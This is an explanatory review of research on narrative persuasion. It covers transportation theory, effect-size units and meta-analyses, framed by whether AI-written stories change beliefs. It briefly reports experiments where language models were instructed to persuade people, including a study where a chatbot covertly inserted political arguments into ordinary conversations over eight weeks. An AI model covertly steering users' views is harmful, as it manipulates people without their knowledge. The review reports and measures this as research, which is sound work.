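# Measuring the persuasive power of AI-written stories

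## Stories, arguments and how persuasion is measured

Narrative persuasion is a change in people's beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour caused by exposure to a story. Researchers in communication, psychology, marketing and public health study it, mostly through experiments, and their interest has grown a great deal since about 2000. They have tested stories ranging from short printed texts to radio dramas and feature films, on topics from cancer screening to immigration. People wrote nearly all of those stories, but large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write stories on request. This raises the question of how much AI-written stories can change readers' beliefs.

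In most research on AI persuasion, a model argues openly for a position and the researchers then ask people what they think. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments of this kind for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 76,977 people in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them on a political issue. A story can convey the same opinion without stating it, which makes its effect harder to define and measure.

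### Stories and arguments

A story, or narrative, is a factual or fictional account of causally connected events that happen to one or more characters. Researchers differ on what else a narrative needs. In *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, Oschatz and Marker (2020) use a common definition from public health that requires a beginning, a middle and an end, a conflict, and some resolution. The philosophers Govier and Ayers (2012) require less in *Logic, Parables, and Argument*, where even a boring report of a board meeting is a narrative if it describes events that lead to some outcome.

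The same philosophers define an argument as one or more claims (the premises) offered as reasons to accept another claim (the conclusion). The reasons don't have to be good. Logicians allow an argument to leave its conclusion unstated, but persuasion researchers usually use the word for a message that openly states its conclusion and supports it, such as a leaflet in a doctor's waiting room.

Suppose a town is deciding whether to close its hospital. Here is an argument for keeping it:

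> The town should keep its hospital open. The next emergency department is fifty minutes away by road, and a patient with a stroke or a heart attack often cannot wait that long. Closing it would also save less than the county would have to spend on extra ambulances.

And here is a story:

> Just after two in the morning Marta found her father on the kitchen floor, unable to lift his left arm or say her name. She got him to the hospital on Mill Street in four minutes, and a doctor was treating him before she had parked the car. In June he gave a long speech at her wedding.

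The story doesn't mention closure, money or what the town should do. A reader who finishes it wanting to keep the hospital has inferred, without being told, that the four minutes mattered, that a longer drive would have ended badly, that other families are in the same position, and that all this justifies the cost. The sociologists Polletta and Redman (2020) argue in *When do stories change our minds?* that stories generally work this way. Few state their moral, so the audience has to connect the events to the larger point.

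A story-consistent belief is a belief about the real world that agrees with what a story shows or implies. Researchers have to choose this belief before they test for it, and the choice is not always obvious. A reader might take from Marta's story that the hospital should stay, or that everyone should learn the signs of a stroke, or that ageing parents should not live alone.

Govier and Ayers tried rewriting parables as arguments with explicit premises, and the difficulties they describe also apply here. One case cannot support a general conclusion unless it is typical of others. If the events are invented, nobody can check whether the premises are true. It may also be unclear what the case represents. They conclude that people can offer arguments through stories, but that doing so probably brings more risks than benefits for anyone who wants well-founded beliefs. Their reason is that a vivid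 story may persuade without giving a relevant reason.

### Cases that are easy to confuse

A novel with an implied moral is a story, even if the moral is obvious. It may also contain arguments, as Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* does in its characters' speeches. An experimenter who used a chapter containing one of these speeches could not tell whether the plot or the speech had persuaded readers. Fables complicate the distinction further. *Empowering Stories*, a paper on how fiction affects readers' sense of control, points out that a fable may state its lesson outright, while other stories convey theirs through what characters do and what happens as a result.

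Personal testimonials are harder to classify. *Operational and Conceptual Trends in Narrative Persuasion Research* (Dahlstrom, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2017) quotes one definition from the literature that covers a personal story, a description of an individual experience, or a personal opinion. That definition includes both "I collapsed at work and the Mill Street doctors got me back on my feet", which is a very short story, and "I have used Mill Street for thirty years and it is wonderful", which is a personal opinion.

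An argument can also contain an anecdote. A councillor might open a speech with Marta's father, then discuss travel times and call for a vote against closure. If the speech changes votes, the anecdote may be only part of the reason. It may even have made the speech less persuasive, since the experiments in *Strategic Storytelling* indicate that combining facts with a story can strengthen or weaken their persuasive effect. For mixed texts like this, it often makes more sense to rate narrativity, the degree to which a text has the features of a story, on a scale than to label the text as a story or not. *ARGUS* (2026) tried both methods on posts from ChangeMyView, an online forum where users try to change one another's opinions. The yes-or-no label was of little use in predicting which posts persuaded, but the scale ratings did predict success. Because this is an association in existing posts,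 it does not establish that the storytelling caused the persuasion.

A case can also serve as evidence. In the argument "A man survived a stroke last March because he reached Mill Street in four minutes, so the hospital saves lives", the case of Marta's father is a premise. Govier and Ayers defend a limited use of such anecdotes. They argue that one case can prove that something happens or is possible, and can refute a claim that it never happens. One case cannot show how often it happens. Health researchers call this narrative evidence and compare it with statistics. News researchers call individuals who illustrate an issue exemplars, and Polletta and Redman note that an exemplar may be just a vivid quotation, with no sequence of events.

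Published experiments have called all of these narratives. Dahlstrom and colleagues examined 199 experiments published between 2000 and 2013, and counted as a narrative anything the original researchers called one. Among the studies that reported word counts, the texts ranged from 47 to 6,750 words, with a median of 625. About 66% of the experiments included material with no obvious persuasive intent, and 39% included openly persuasive material (some used both). So one study of "narrative" may have tested an advertisement and another a piece of literary fiction.

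### The basic persuasion experiment

To find out whether Marta's story changes minds, a researcher could recruit 1,000 people and ask each how strongly they agree, from 0 to 100, that the town should keep its hospital. A computer then assigns them at random to two groups. One group reads the story. The other, the control group, reads a placebo, a text of similar length about something unrelated. Everyone answers the question again, and the effect of the story is the difference between the two groups' average final answers.

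Apart from chance differences, random assignment makes the groups alike in age, politics, prior opinion and everything else, including things nobody measured. The control group shows how much answers would have changed anyway, since people sometimes answer differently the second time for no particular reason. The researcher can use the answers given before the reading to correct for chance differences at the start, which makes the estimate more precise.

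Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, used this arrangement in one part of a larger study. Some participants talked with a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Control participants chatted about their impressions of autumn. Both groups answered the same questions immediately before and after.

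Other researchers question each participant only once. Adornetti (2023), in *Investigating conspiracy theories in the light of narrative persuasion*, discusses two studies that used an episode of *The X-Files* in which the heroes uncover a global conspiracy. One group answered a questionnaire on conspiracy beliefs after watching the episode, and the control group answered it before watching. The episode did not make viewers more conspiratorial; in the first study, the control group agreed slightly more with two of the beliefs. Adornetti objects that the control group may have been more conspiratorial to begin with, and recommends questioning both groups before and after the episode. This objection is strongest when groups are small, because random assignment makes large groups similar.

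Asking beforehand has a drawback too, because a person who has just answered a question about a hospital and then reads a story about one can guess the purpose of the study. This is a particular problem for research on stories, since one of their supposed advantages is that readers do not notice an attempt to persuade them. Researchers can hide the question among many others or ask it some days earlier.

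What an experiment can show depends on what its control group reads. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) separates studies whose control group received nothing or a placebo from studies whose comparison group received the same information in non-narrative form. The first kind can show that a story has an effect, but only the second can show whether telling it as a story added anything. It is difficult to give both groups the same information. The two hospital texts above don't do so, because the argument includes travel times and ambulance costs that the story lacks, and those facts could explain a difference between their readers. Only 27% of the experiments that Dahlstrom and colleagues examined compared a narrative with a non-narrative message.

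Researchers also differ in what they measure afterwards. A belief is about what is true (the hospital saves lives), an attitude is a judgement for or against something (the hospital should stay open), an intention is a plan to act (to sign a petition), and behaviour is the action itself (signing it). A change in one does not guarantee a change in the next.

### Effect sizes: d, r and percentage points

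If the control group averages 50 on the 0–100 scale after reading and the story group averages 55, the simplest way to report the effect is as 5 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues use this unit. In their experiments, a conversation with the most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved opinions by about 12 points.

Percentage points can also measure a change in the share of people who hold a view, which is a different quantity. Suppose the average answer is 50 in the control group and 55 in the story group, and answers in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 25 points. Half of the control group then scores above 50, compared with about 58% of the story group. If scores above 50 count as support, the story raises the average score by 5 points and the share of supporters by 8 percentage points.

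The standardised difference, d, makes results comparable between studies that used different scales. It is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups:

d = (55 − 50) / 25 = 0.20

The story moved the average by a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.20). Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, suggests a more intuitive way to express such an effect, as the chance that a random person from one group scores higher than a random person from the other. Here that chance is about 56%, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

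Some researchers instead calculate d by dividing by the standard deviation of people's *changes*, which is usually smaller because people's earlier and later answers are similar. If those answers correlate at 0.8, the changes have a standard deviation of about 16 points, and the same 5-point effect gives a d of 0.32.

A correlation, r, measures how closely two things go together, from −1 through 0 to 1. It can describe an experiment, if one of the two things is which group a person was in. With equal groups the conversion is

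r = d / √(d² + 4) = 0.20 / √4.04 ≈ 0.10

Squaring r gives the share of the variation in answers that group membership accounts for, here 1%. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined studies of stories and beliefs and found an r of 0.17, which corresponds to a d of about 0.35. Both numbers measure the same effect, but a reader who compared them without converting would think one effect was twice as large as the other.

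Velez and colleagues report their results in several units. A single open conversation about basic income shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale, and shifted support on one yes-or-no version of the question by 21 percentage points. In the main part of their study, a chatbot slipped arguments about basic income into ordinary conversations over eight weeks. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points, and support by 1 percentage point.

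Textbooks often label a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens calls these values arbitrary and points out that a programme that reliably reduced suicides would matter a great deal even with a d of only 0.1. Comparing an effect with those in similar studies is a better guide than the labels. Readers also need an estimate's margin of error. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.31 to 0.41 for the open conversation and from zero to 0.07 for the eight weeks of covert persuasion. A statistically non-significant result does not prove that a story had no effect. Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues (2025), in *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, recommend testing separately whether any effect is too small to matter.

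### Enjoyment, absorption and belief

A person can enjoy Marta's story, become absorbed in it, or come to think that the town should keep its hospital. Studies often fail to distinguish between these three outcomes.

Enjoyment is the pleasure or satisfaction a person gets from an activity. *Stories in Action* treats it as one of the things that draw people into a story, and therefore as distinct from absorption itself. Absorption, which researchers usually call transportation, combines attention, mental imagery and emotion. They measure it by asking readers how far they agree with statements about their experience. One such statement, quoted by Polletta and Redman, is that activity in the room was not on the reader's mind. Persuasion is distinct from both enjoyment and absorption, and Rahmani and colleagues left enjoyment out of their analysis of persuasive effects because it was not one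 of the outcomes they were studying.

Adding detail about a character can make a story less persuasive. Polletta and Redman describe an experiment with a story about a 15-year-old boy who struggled with obesity in a neighbourhood without nutritious food. Participants who read a version with more about the boy and his thoughts and feelings empathised with him less than other readers did, and were less likely to support policies to improve the food supply. This may be because many Americans regard obesity as a failure of will, and the extra detail did not change that view.

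Often, though, absorption and belief do go together. In an experiment by the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock, people read about a psychiatric patient who murders a young girl, and the more absorbed readers were more inclined to favour restrictions on psychiatric patients. Absorption may have persuaded them, but Polletta and Redman also report that people's existing beliefs affect how willing they are to be absorbed, so readers who already feared psychiatric patients may have found it easier to become absorbed in the story. Asking about beliefs beforehand helps to separate the two explanations. A stronger test is to assign people at random to conditions that make absorption more or less likely, and then compare their beliefs.

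## How theory says a story persuades

Transportation theory is the best-known explanation of why absorbed readers often come to agree with a story. It began with *Experiencing Narrative Worlds* (1993), in which the psychologist Richard Gerrig compared a reader to a traveller who goes some distance from home, loses touch with parts of the world left behind, and comes back somewhat changed. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) developed this comparison into a theory of persuasion, wrote a questionnaire to measure transportation, and ran four experiments.

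### Transportation theory

In Green and Brock's account, a transported reader's attention, mental imagery and emotions are all focused on the events of the story. Such a reader may not notice someone entering the room, and may overlook facts that contradict the story. Green and Brock suggest that being transported changes beliefs in several ways.

One way a story can persuade is by reducing counterarguing, which means thinking of objections to a message. Green and Brock draw on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's proposal that people believe what they read by default and that disbelieving takes extra effort. An absorbed reader has little attention left for that effort and little wish to interrupt the story. Someone caught up in Marta's drive to the hospital is unlikely to stop and ask how many patients a year arrive with minutes to spare.

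Vivid imagery may also make a story's events feel like something the reader has lived through, and direct experience strongly shapes attitudes. An experiment in *Empowering Stories* supports the view that imagery contributes to absorption. In it, 77 people read or watched excerpts from Disney stories. People who reported weak mental imagery were less absorbed by the texts than by the films (about 4.2 versus 5.3 on a seven-point scale), while the medium made no reliable difference for people with vivid imagery.

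Finally, readers may grow attached to a character and give more weight to what that character believes or goes through. A storyteller can create a trusted person within the text, whereas the speaker's credibility in an argument usually comes from outside it.

Theories of persuasion by argument describe a different process. In the elaboration likelihood model of the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, people who are motivated and able to think about a message weigh its reasons, which Petty and Cacioppo call elaboration. Other people rely on shortcuts, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert. Elaboration makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so, because people compare the message with what they already know. A transported reader focuses on the events of the story instead of making that comparison.

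If readers treat a story as an argument and the reasons it implies are weak, those who engage with it more closely should be less convinced. Transportation theory predicts that they will be more convinced, because absorption in the story keeps them from examining those reasons.

### Measuring transportation

Green and Brock's Transportation Scale has 15 statements, which readers rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much") after finishing a story. Eleven apply to any story, such as "I wanted to learn how the narrative ended" and "The narrative affected me emotionally". The other four describe having a vivid image of particular characters or parts of the setting. Researchers reverse the scores for three statements that indicate a lack of absorption, such as "I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative". They then add up the scores for a total between 15 and 105. Many later studies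 report the average rating instead, so a total of 72 becomes 4.8.

A score is informative mainly in comparison with others, because no set score separates transported readers from the rest. Green and Brock's students averaged between 70 and 75 for the murder story mentioned earlier ("Murder at the Mall", a true account of a stabbing), and 59 for a detective story from a popular magazine. When Green and Brock replaced the murder with a clown blowing bubbles, the average fell from 74 to 62. In their first three experiments they divided readers into high and low groups at the median, which was 72, 69 and 76. A reader who scored 74 would have been in the high group in the first experiment and the low group in the third.

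*The Transportation Scale* (Appel, Gnambs and colleagues, 2015) introduced a short form with six statements. Two concern mental involvement and picturing oneself in the scene, two concern images of characters, one concerns emotion, and one concerns wanting to know the ending. The score is the average rating, from 1 to 7. The short form omits "The events in the narrative have changed my life", which comes close to measuring whether the story had an effect and so overlaps with the outcome that transportation is supposed to explain.

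Scores on the two forms correlate at about 0.94, but the scores are not interchangeable. Appel and colleagues randomly assigned 301 online participants to one form or the other, and scores averaged 5.17 on the short form and 4.52 on the long one. A researcher who measured one story with the short form and another with the long form could mistake this gap for a difference between the stories.

The same experiment leaves it unclear what readers are rating. Appel and colleagues cut two stories into ten sections and shuffled the sections for half of the participants. Shuffling reduced absorption in a story about a bad date from 4.73 to 4.25, but barely affected scores for a story about a pregnant woman and her husband (5.21 and 5.17). Perhaps readers could still piece the second story together. They may also have been rating how much its subject interested or moved them, which would not depend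 on the order of events.

Both forms ask readers about an experience that has already ended, so errors of memory and judgement can affect the answers. A reader who feels sad at the end may conclude that the story must have been absorbing. A single score also hides changes during the story. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) describes research that used reaction times to track attention during film excerpts and found that it was most focused at suspenseful moments. In another study, people continuously rated their attention and sense of presence. Those who were more transported also thought more about themselves and the real world, which fits poorly with the original idea that the real world becomes inaccessible.

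Measures of heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity do not depend on memory, but they are hard to interpret. Green and Appel warn against inferring a mental process from activity in one brain region, because one region can take part in many processes.

### Green and Brock's experiments

The first three experiments used "Murder at the Mall". After reading it, students answered questions on beliefs that the story implied but did not state: that stabbings are common, that psychiatric patients need more supervision, and that the world is unjust. In all three experiments, readers who were more transported agreed more with each belief. The table gives the differences as d, calculated from Green and Brock's averages and standard deviations.

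| Story-consistent belief | Experiment 1 (97 students) | Experiment 2 (69 students) | Experiment 3 (274 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabbings are common | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Psychiatric patients need restrictions | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| The world is unjust | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Several of these differences were too small to be statistically reliable in a single experiment, but when Green and Brock combined the three experiments, the difference was reliable for each belief.

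Green and Brock also looked for signs of reduced counterarguing. Their usual method, asking people to list their thoughts and counting those for and against the message, did not work because students wrote things like "Horrifying", which is neither. In the second experiment, they asked students to go back through the story and circle "false notes", anything that contradicted a fact or did not make sense. The less transported readers circled about 10.5 passages on average, and the more transported readers about 4. Absorption may have made readers less critical, but noticing implausible details would also have made it harder to become absorbed.

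To settle the direction of cause, Green and Brock tried to change transportation through instructions. They asked some students to imagine themselves as an actor playing the victim's sister, and others to look for words too hard for a fourth-grader (aged nine or ten). In the second experiment, average transportation was 74 in the actor group, 71 in a group that read normally, and 65 in the word-search group, but these differences were not statistically reliable. Several students in the word-search group said they had become caught up in the story and forgotten the task. In the third experiment, the actor instructions again made no difference.

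The fourth experiment used a milder story, "Two Were Left", in which a boy and his dog are stranded on an ice floe without food. Each considers killing the other, but neither does, and a pilot rescues them. Green and Brock had 166 students read it, either normally or while looking for difficult words. This time, they checked that the students understood the task before starting. Another 135 students read an unrelated story or none. All the students then rated statements about loyalty and friendship from 1 to 7.

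Normal readers reported more transportation than word-searchers (63.8 against 59.0) and agreed more with the story's values (4.86 against 4.65, a d of about 0.34). The control groups averaged 4.50. Since students did not choose their instructions, differences in prior beliefs probably don't explain the gap between the two groups of readers.

However, looking for difficult words may have affected more than absorption. The word-searchers made slightly more mistakes on a short memory test, and when Green and Brock adjusted for this, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically reliable (p = 0.10). They reply that memory scores did not themselves predict beliefs. A more basic problem is that the same task would probably make an argument less persuasive too, because people looking for difficult words pay less attention to reasons. The experiment is evidence that engagement with a text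 helps it persuade, but it does not show that stories and arguments persuade by different processes.

### The same story as fact and as fiction

In all four experiments, Green and Brock also varied whether they presented the story as fact or fiction. Some students read "Murder at the Mall" as a newspaper report, and others read it as a short story from a fiction magazine. In the third experiment, another group read that the events came from a doctor's dream. The labels did not reliably change transportation or beliefs in the full samples.

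If this held up, it would distinguish stories from arguments, since people usually find an argument less convincing when they distrust its source. But many students had not taken in the label. In the third experiment, 91 later gave the wrong answer when asked whether the story was true. Among those who answered correctly, the results were inconsistent. In the first experiment, students who thought they had read fiction rated stabbings as more common. In the second, students who thought they had read a true report were more in favour of restricting psychiatric patients (95.7 against 84.5 on a scale from 0 to 120).

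For "Two Were Left", Green and Brock made students confirm the label before reading. Nearly all could later recall it, and they still found no reliable difference between labels. This is better evidence, but the experiment had only about 80 readers per label, which gave it about an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The choice of beliefs also matters. Whether people should be loyal to their friends does not depend on whether one boy was really stranded with his dog. How often people are stabbed in shopping centres is a factual question, so readers have more reason to care whether the reported stabbing took place.

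### Identification and the extended elaboration likelihood model

Jonathan Cohen, a communication researcher, defined identification in 2001 as a process in which people temporarily lose awareness of themselves and connect emotionally and mentally with a character, taking on the character's perspective and goals. Identification differs from transportation, which concerns the story as a whole. A reader can be absorbed in a murder mystery without sharing any suspect's point of view. Identification also differs from liking, since a reader could like Marta's father without experiencing the night through his eyes.

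If readers identify with the character whose perspective they follow, a change of perspective should change their opinions even when the facts stay the same. Suppose a longer version of the hospital story includes both Marta and a county official who has to find money for ambulances. One group reads it from Marta's perspective and another from the official's, with the same events and facts in both versions. The first group should be more in favour of keeping the hospital. A theory of argument would predict no difference, because both groups read the same reasons.

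The communication researchers Michael Slater and Donna Rouner proposed the extended elaboration likelihood model in 2002. In the original model, people examine a message more carefully when the issue matters to them. Slater and Rouner argued that people's engagement with a story depends more on the plot and characters than on the issue. They also argued that people who are absorbed in a story and identify with its characters do little counterarguing, so a story might influence people who would reject the same view in an argument. For this to work, the persuasive content must not be so obtrusive that it breaks their absorption.

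Their model predicts that when people read an argument against their position, those who care most about the issue will counterargue most. When they read a story, counterarguing should depend mainly on how absorbed they are, and adding an obvious appeal should make them counterargue again. The later entertainment overcoming resistance model extends this reasoning to other kinds of resistance. Other researchers explain that stories change people's sense of their own risk by making them feel close to a character who experiences the danger.

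Transportation and identification are hard to separate with questionnaires. The two experiments in *Empowering Stories* measured identification using statements such as wanting the protagonist to achieve his or her goals. Scores for identification and transportation correlated at 0.88 in the first experiment and 0.76 in the second. Because the scores overlapped so much, the researchers could not estimate how much identification and transportation each contributed to persuasion.

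### Does transportation cause belief change?

Most studies measure how absorbed readers are but do not try to change it. Transportation theory predicts a correlation between absorption and belief, and meta-analyses have found one across many studies, but it could have other causes.

One possible explanation is that absorbed readers already agreed with the story. Green and Brock tested this by asking 50 students about their beliefs five to nine weeks before they read "Murder at the Mall". The students' earlier beliefs did not predict transportation, but transportation predicted a change in some beliefs. This is evidence against the explanation but does not rule it out, because a study of 50 people would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.3 more than 40% of the time.

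Personality and perceived realism could also matter. Appel and Richter's *Transportation and Need for Affect in Narrative Persuasion* (2010) linked transportation to need for affect, a tendency to seek out emotional experiences. People with this tendency might respond more strongly to a story's emotional content for reasons unrelated to absorption. In Green's *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* (2004), 152 students read about a gay man attending his college fraternity reunion, and those who found the story more realistic also reported more transportation. A student with gay friends might find such a story more realistic, become absorbed more easily, and already hold more favourable views of gay people.

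The influence could also run the other way, if people who have changed their minds remember the story as more absorbing. In Green and Brock's first experiment, students answered questions about their beliefs before rating their transportation.

Researchers often respond with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, which here is transportation. They estimate how much the treatment changes transportation and how strongly transportation correlates with belief among people who received the same treatment, then multiply the two. Random assignment makes the first estimate causal, but the second is a correlation that any of the explanations above could account for.

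A better starting point is to change absorption without changing the story or giving people a distracting task. The second experiment in *Empowering Stories* did this with film reviews. Its 56 participants, mostly psychology students, all watched *The Butterfly Circus*, a 23-minute film about a man born without arms or legs who becomes a circus star. Before watching, half read a review that praised the film's acting, suspense and emotional power, and half read one that criticised them. One to two weeks earlier, everyone had answered questions about how much control they had over their lives. The researchers paired people with similar answers and randomly chose which member of each pair read which review.

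The favourable review raised transportation from 5.36 to 6.05 on the seven-point scale, and identification from 4.61 to 5.54. It also affected one of the two beliefs. Participants' belief that they controlled what happened in their lives rose by 0.28 points on a six-point scale after the favourable review and by 0.06 after the unfavourable one, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation of participants' scores. The researchers had also expected participants' confidence that they could handle difficult situations to change, but it rose by about the same small amount in both groups. The researchers suggest that the four-point scale for this question may have been too coarse.

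All participants watched the same film and were randomly assigned a review, so differences in personality, prior knowledge or earlier beliefs are unlikely to explain the result, as they might in a correlational study. But the researchers randomised the review rather than absorption, and the review could have affected beliefs without making anyone more absorbed. Praise for a moving film about overcoming adversity might itself be encouraging, or might suggest to participants how they should respond. A group that read the review without watching the film would have helped to test this.

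The mediation analysis is consistent with such routes. The favourable review increased the change in control beliefs by about 0.70 standard deviations (of the changes, which vary less than the scores). The researchers estimated that 0.21 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.58), or roughly 30% of the total, passed through transportation. Some of the remainder may reflect an imprecise questionnaire, and some may have nothing to do with transportation. When the researchers replaced transportation with identification in the analysis, the estimate was almost the same (0.19), so the experiment does not favour either theory.

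A larger experiment with reviews had weaker results. Gebbers, de Wit and Appel (2017), in *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds and the Motivation to Change Health-Related Behavior*, showed 190 students a 100-second film in which a drunk driver kills a young woman. A favourable review raised transportation from 4.95 to 5.34 (d = 0.31). Viewers who were more transported saw drinking before driving as more dangerous. But in the full statistical model, transportation had no reliable direct link to their confidence that they could avoid drinking before driving or to the benefits they expected from avoiding it.

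Gebbers and colleagues did find a link from the review to transportation (absorption in the story) and another from transportation to perceived danger. Multiplying the two gives an expected effect of the review on perceived danger of only about d = 0.08, and a researcher would need nearly 5,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A review can change absorption without changing the story, but unless it changes absorption much more than this one did, researchers will learn little from small experiments about whether absorption changes beliefs.

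## What meta-analyses of human-written stories find

Many experiments on stories are too small to detect the effects that stories usually have. A meta-analysis addresses this by combining their results. Researchers collect the studies that address a question, convert the results to one unit and average them, giving more weight to more precise results. They call this average the pooled effect.

The average can mislead if the results differ so much that it describes no particular study well. Researchers call this variation heterogeneity and often report it as I², the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain. The average will also be too high if journals have rejected studies that found no effect. A small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so when small studies report larger effects than big ones, some small studies with weaker results are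 probably missing.

The pooled effect also differs quite a lot depending on whether stories are compared with no message or with an argument or a set of statistics.

### Stories compared with no message

Braddock and Dillard pooled results for four outcomes separately. The correlation of 0.17 for beliefs (a d of about 0.35), mentioned earlier, comes from 37 results and 7,376 people. They found 0.19 for attitudes (40 results, 7,132 people), 0.17 for intentions (28 results, 5,211 people) and 0.23 for behaviour (5 results, 978 people). Rearranging the earlier conversion formula gives, for attitudes:

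d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.38 / √0.964 ≈ 0.39

The estimated effect is 0.35 for intentions and 0.47 for behaviour. According to The Decision Lab's *Can stories change us?*, a summary for practitioners, the five behaviour results varied no more than chance would explain. But five results are too few to say much about variation, and the behaviour estimate is the least secure of the four.

Rahmani and colleagues made the same comparison with newer experiments on film, television and radio. They pooled 319 findings from 63 comparisons between a story and either an unrelated message or no message. The overall effect was 0.24 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.33. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is about 6 points.

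Part of the gap between 0.24 and Braddock and Dillard's figures comes from the choice of outcomes. Rahmani and colleagues also included perceived social norms (what people think others do or approve of) and priorities (how important people think an issue is), and found no reliable effect on either. They found effects of 0.32 on beliefs, 0.28 on attitudes and 0.30 on intentions, which are closer to the older results. The effect on behaviour was 0.21, less than half the older figure.

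One of their coding rules probably raised these estimates a little. When the original researchers had not clearly predicted an effect's direction, Rahmani and colleagues recorded its size and ignored its sign, so a story that backfired would count as a success. They found no sign of publication bias. Across all 377 of their findings, including those from comparisons with non-narrative messages, effects were no larger in small studies than in big ones (p = 0.83). Their search also covered unpublished dissertations.

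### Stories compared with arguments and statistics

The advantage over a plain message is smaller. *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) combined 34 comparisons from 25 studies with 9,330 participants. The control groups received non-narrative health messages, mostly factual arguments about risks. The pooled correlation was 0.063, equivalent to a d of about 0.13. Three of the comparisons come from a study of HPV vaccination. Rahmani and colleagues excluded that study because its control group also included people who had received no message.

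Oschatz and Marker found nearly the same advantage for stories. In their 14 studies, which each tested a single exposure to a story, the advantage immediately afterward was 0.14 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.24). The two estimates are not fully independent, since the meta-analyses share at least two studies. Rahmani and colleagues found a larger advantage, 0.23, but they had only 14 comparisons and a confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.60. That interval is compatible with no advantage and with one much larger than anyone else has found.

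Shen and colleagues cite an older meta-analysis that found the opposite. In 1997, Allen and Preiss found statistical evidence more persuasive than narrative evidence, with a correlation of 0.10. Shen and colleagues suggest that newer studies, better-produced videos and their own focus on health might explain the disagreement.

The table puts these results in one unit. The last column assumes a standard deviation of 25 points.

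| Meta-analysis | What the story was compared with | Result as reported | d | Points on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braddock and Dillard, beliefs only | No story | r = 0.17 | 0.35 | 8.6 |
| Rahmani and colleagues, all outcomes | No message or an unrelated one | 0.236 SD | 0.24 | 5.9 |
| Rahmani and colleagues, all outcomes | The same information without a story | 0.231 SD (not significant) | 0.23 | 5.8 |
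| Oschatz and Marker, all outcomes | A non-narrative message | d = 0.14 | 0.14 | 3.5 |
| Shen and colleagues, all outcomes | A non-narrative health message | r = 0.063 | 0.13 | 3.2 |
| Allen and Preiss | Statistical evidence | r = 0.101 in favour of statistics | −0.20 | −5.1 |

If a story moves people by 6 to 9 points and beats a plain message by about 3, the plain message must move them by about 3 to 6 points. This estimate is rough because the numbers come from different experiments, but it suggests that a leaflet with the facts about Mill Street's travel times would have perhaps half or more of the effect of Marta's story.

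For beliefs, the story's advantage may be close to zero. Oschatz and Marker found an advantage of 0.17 for attitudes and 0.16 for intentions, but only 0.02 for beliefs. Rahmani and colleagues found 0.01 for beliefs. Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues, in *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more, while stories influenced intentions more. Their explanation is that statistics and beliefs both have to do mainly with thinking, while stories and intentions have more to do with feeling. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025) also links narrative evidence to stronger intentions, as well as to a greater sense of risk. The meta-analyses disagree about attitudes, with Oschatz and Marker finding an advantage for stories and Zebregs and colleagues finding one for statistics.

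Results vary widely between experiments. In Shen and colleagues' 34 comparisons, d ranged from about −0.59 to 0.47, and the plain message did better in 9. Much of this variation is chance, but the heterogeneity test they report implies an I² of about 60% and a true advantage for stories that varies between studies with a standard deviation of roughly 0.15. With an average advantage of 0.13, the plain message would be more persuasive in about a fifth of settings.

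A preregistered experiment from 2024, *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?*, seems to be such a case. About 1,300 people read either a narrative or a non-narrative text about a product called BenoZenad. Support for licensing it averaged 58.4 out of 100 after the narrative and 63.1 after the non-narrative text, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations.

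Shen and colleagues report no test for publication bias, but their list of results allows a rough one. Weighting each result only by its number of participants gives large studies far more influence, and the average correlation is then 0.065. Their own average is 0.063, so small studies do not seem to have inflated it.

### Absorption and persuasion across studies

*The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014) is a meta-analysis of transportation itself, the experience of being absorbed in a story. It gathers 132 results from 76 published and unpublished articles to examine what accompanies transportation and what follows from it.

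| Outcome | Results | Participants | Correlation with transportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responses | 13 | 2,047 | 0.57 |
| Attitudes | 31 | 4,121 | 0.44 |
| Intentions | 9 | 1,129 | 0.31 |
| Beliefs | 13 | 1,706 | 0.26 |
| Thoughts about the story's content | 8 | 1,730 | 0.20 |
| Critical thoughts | 7 | 2,373 | −0.20 |

Random error in questionnaires weakens correlations, so van Laer and colleagues divided each correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability. This correction makes only a small difference; for attitudes, it raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.44.

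These correlations describe differences between more and less absorbed people who all received a story. They don't measure how those people differ from people who received none, so the d of 0.98 that the formula above gives for 0.44 isn't comparable with the much smaller effects of stories. Van Laer and colleagues also define attitude as how favourably people judge the story's plot, so some of the 0.44 may reflect absorbed readers liking the story. That would help to explain why the correlation for beliefs is so much lower.

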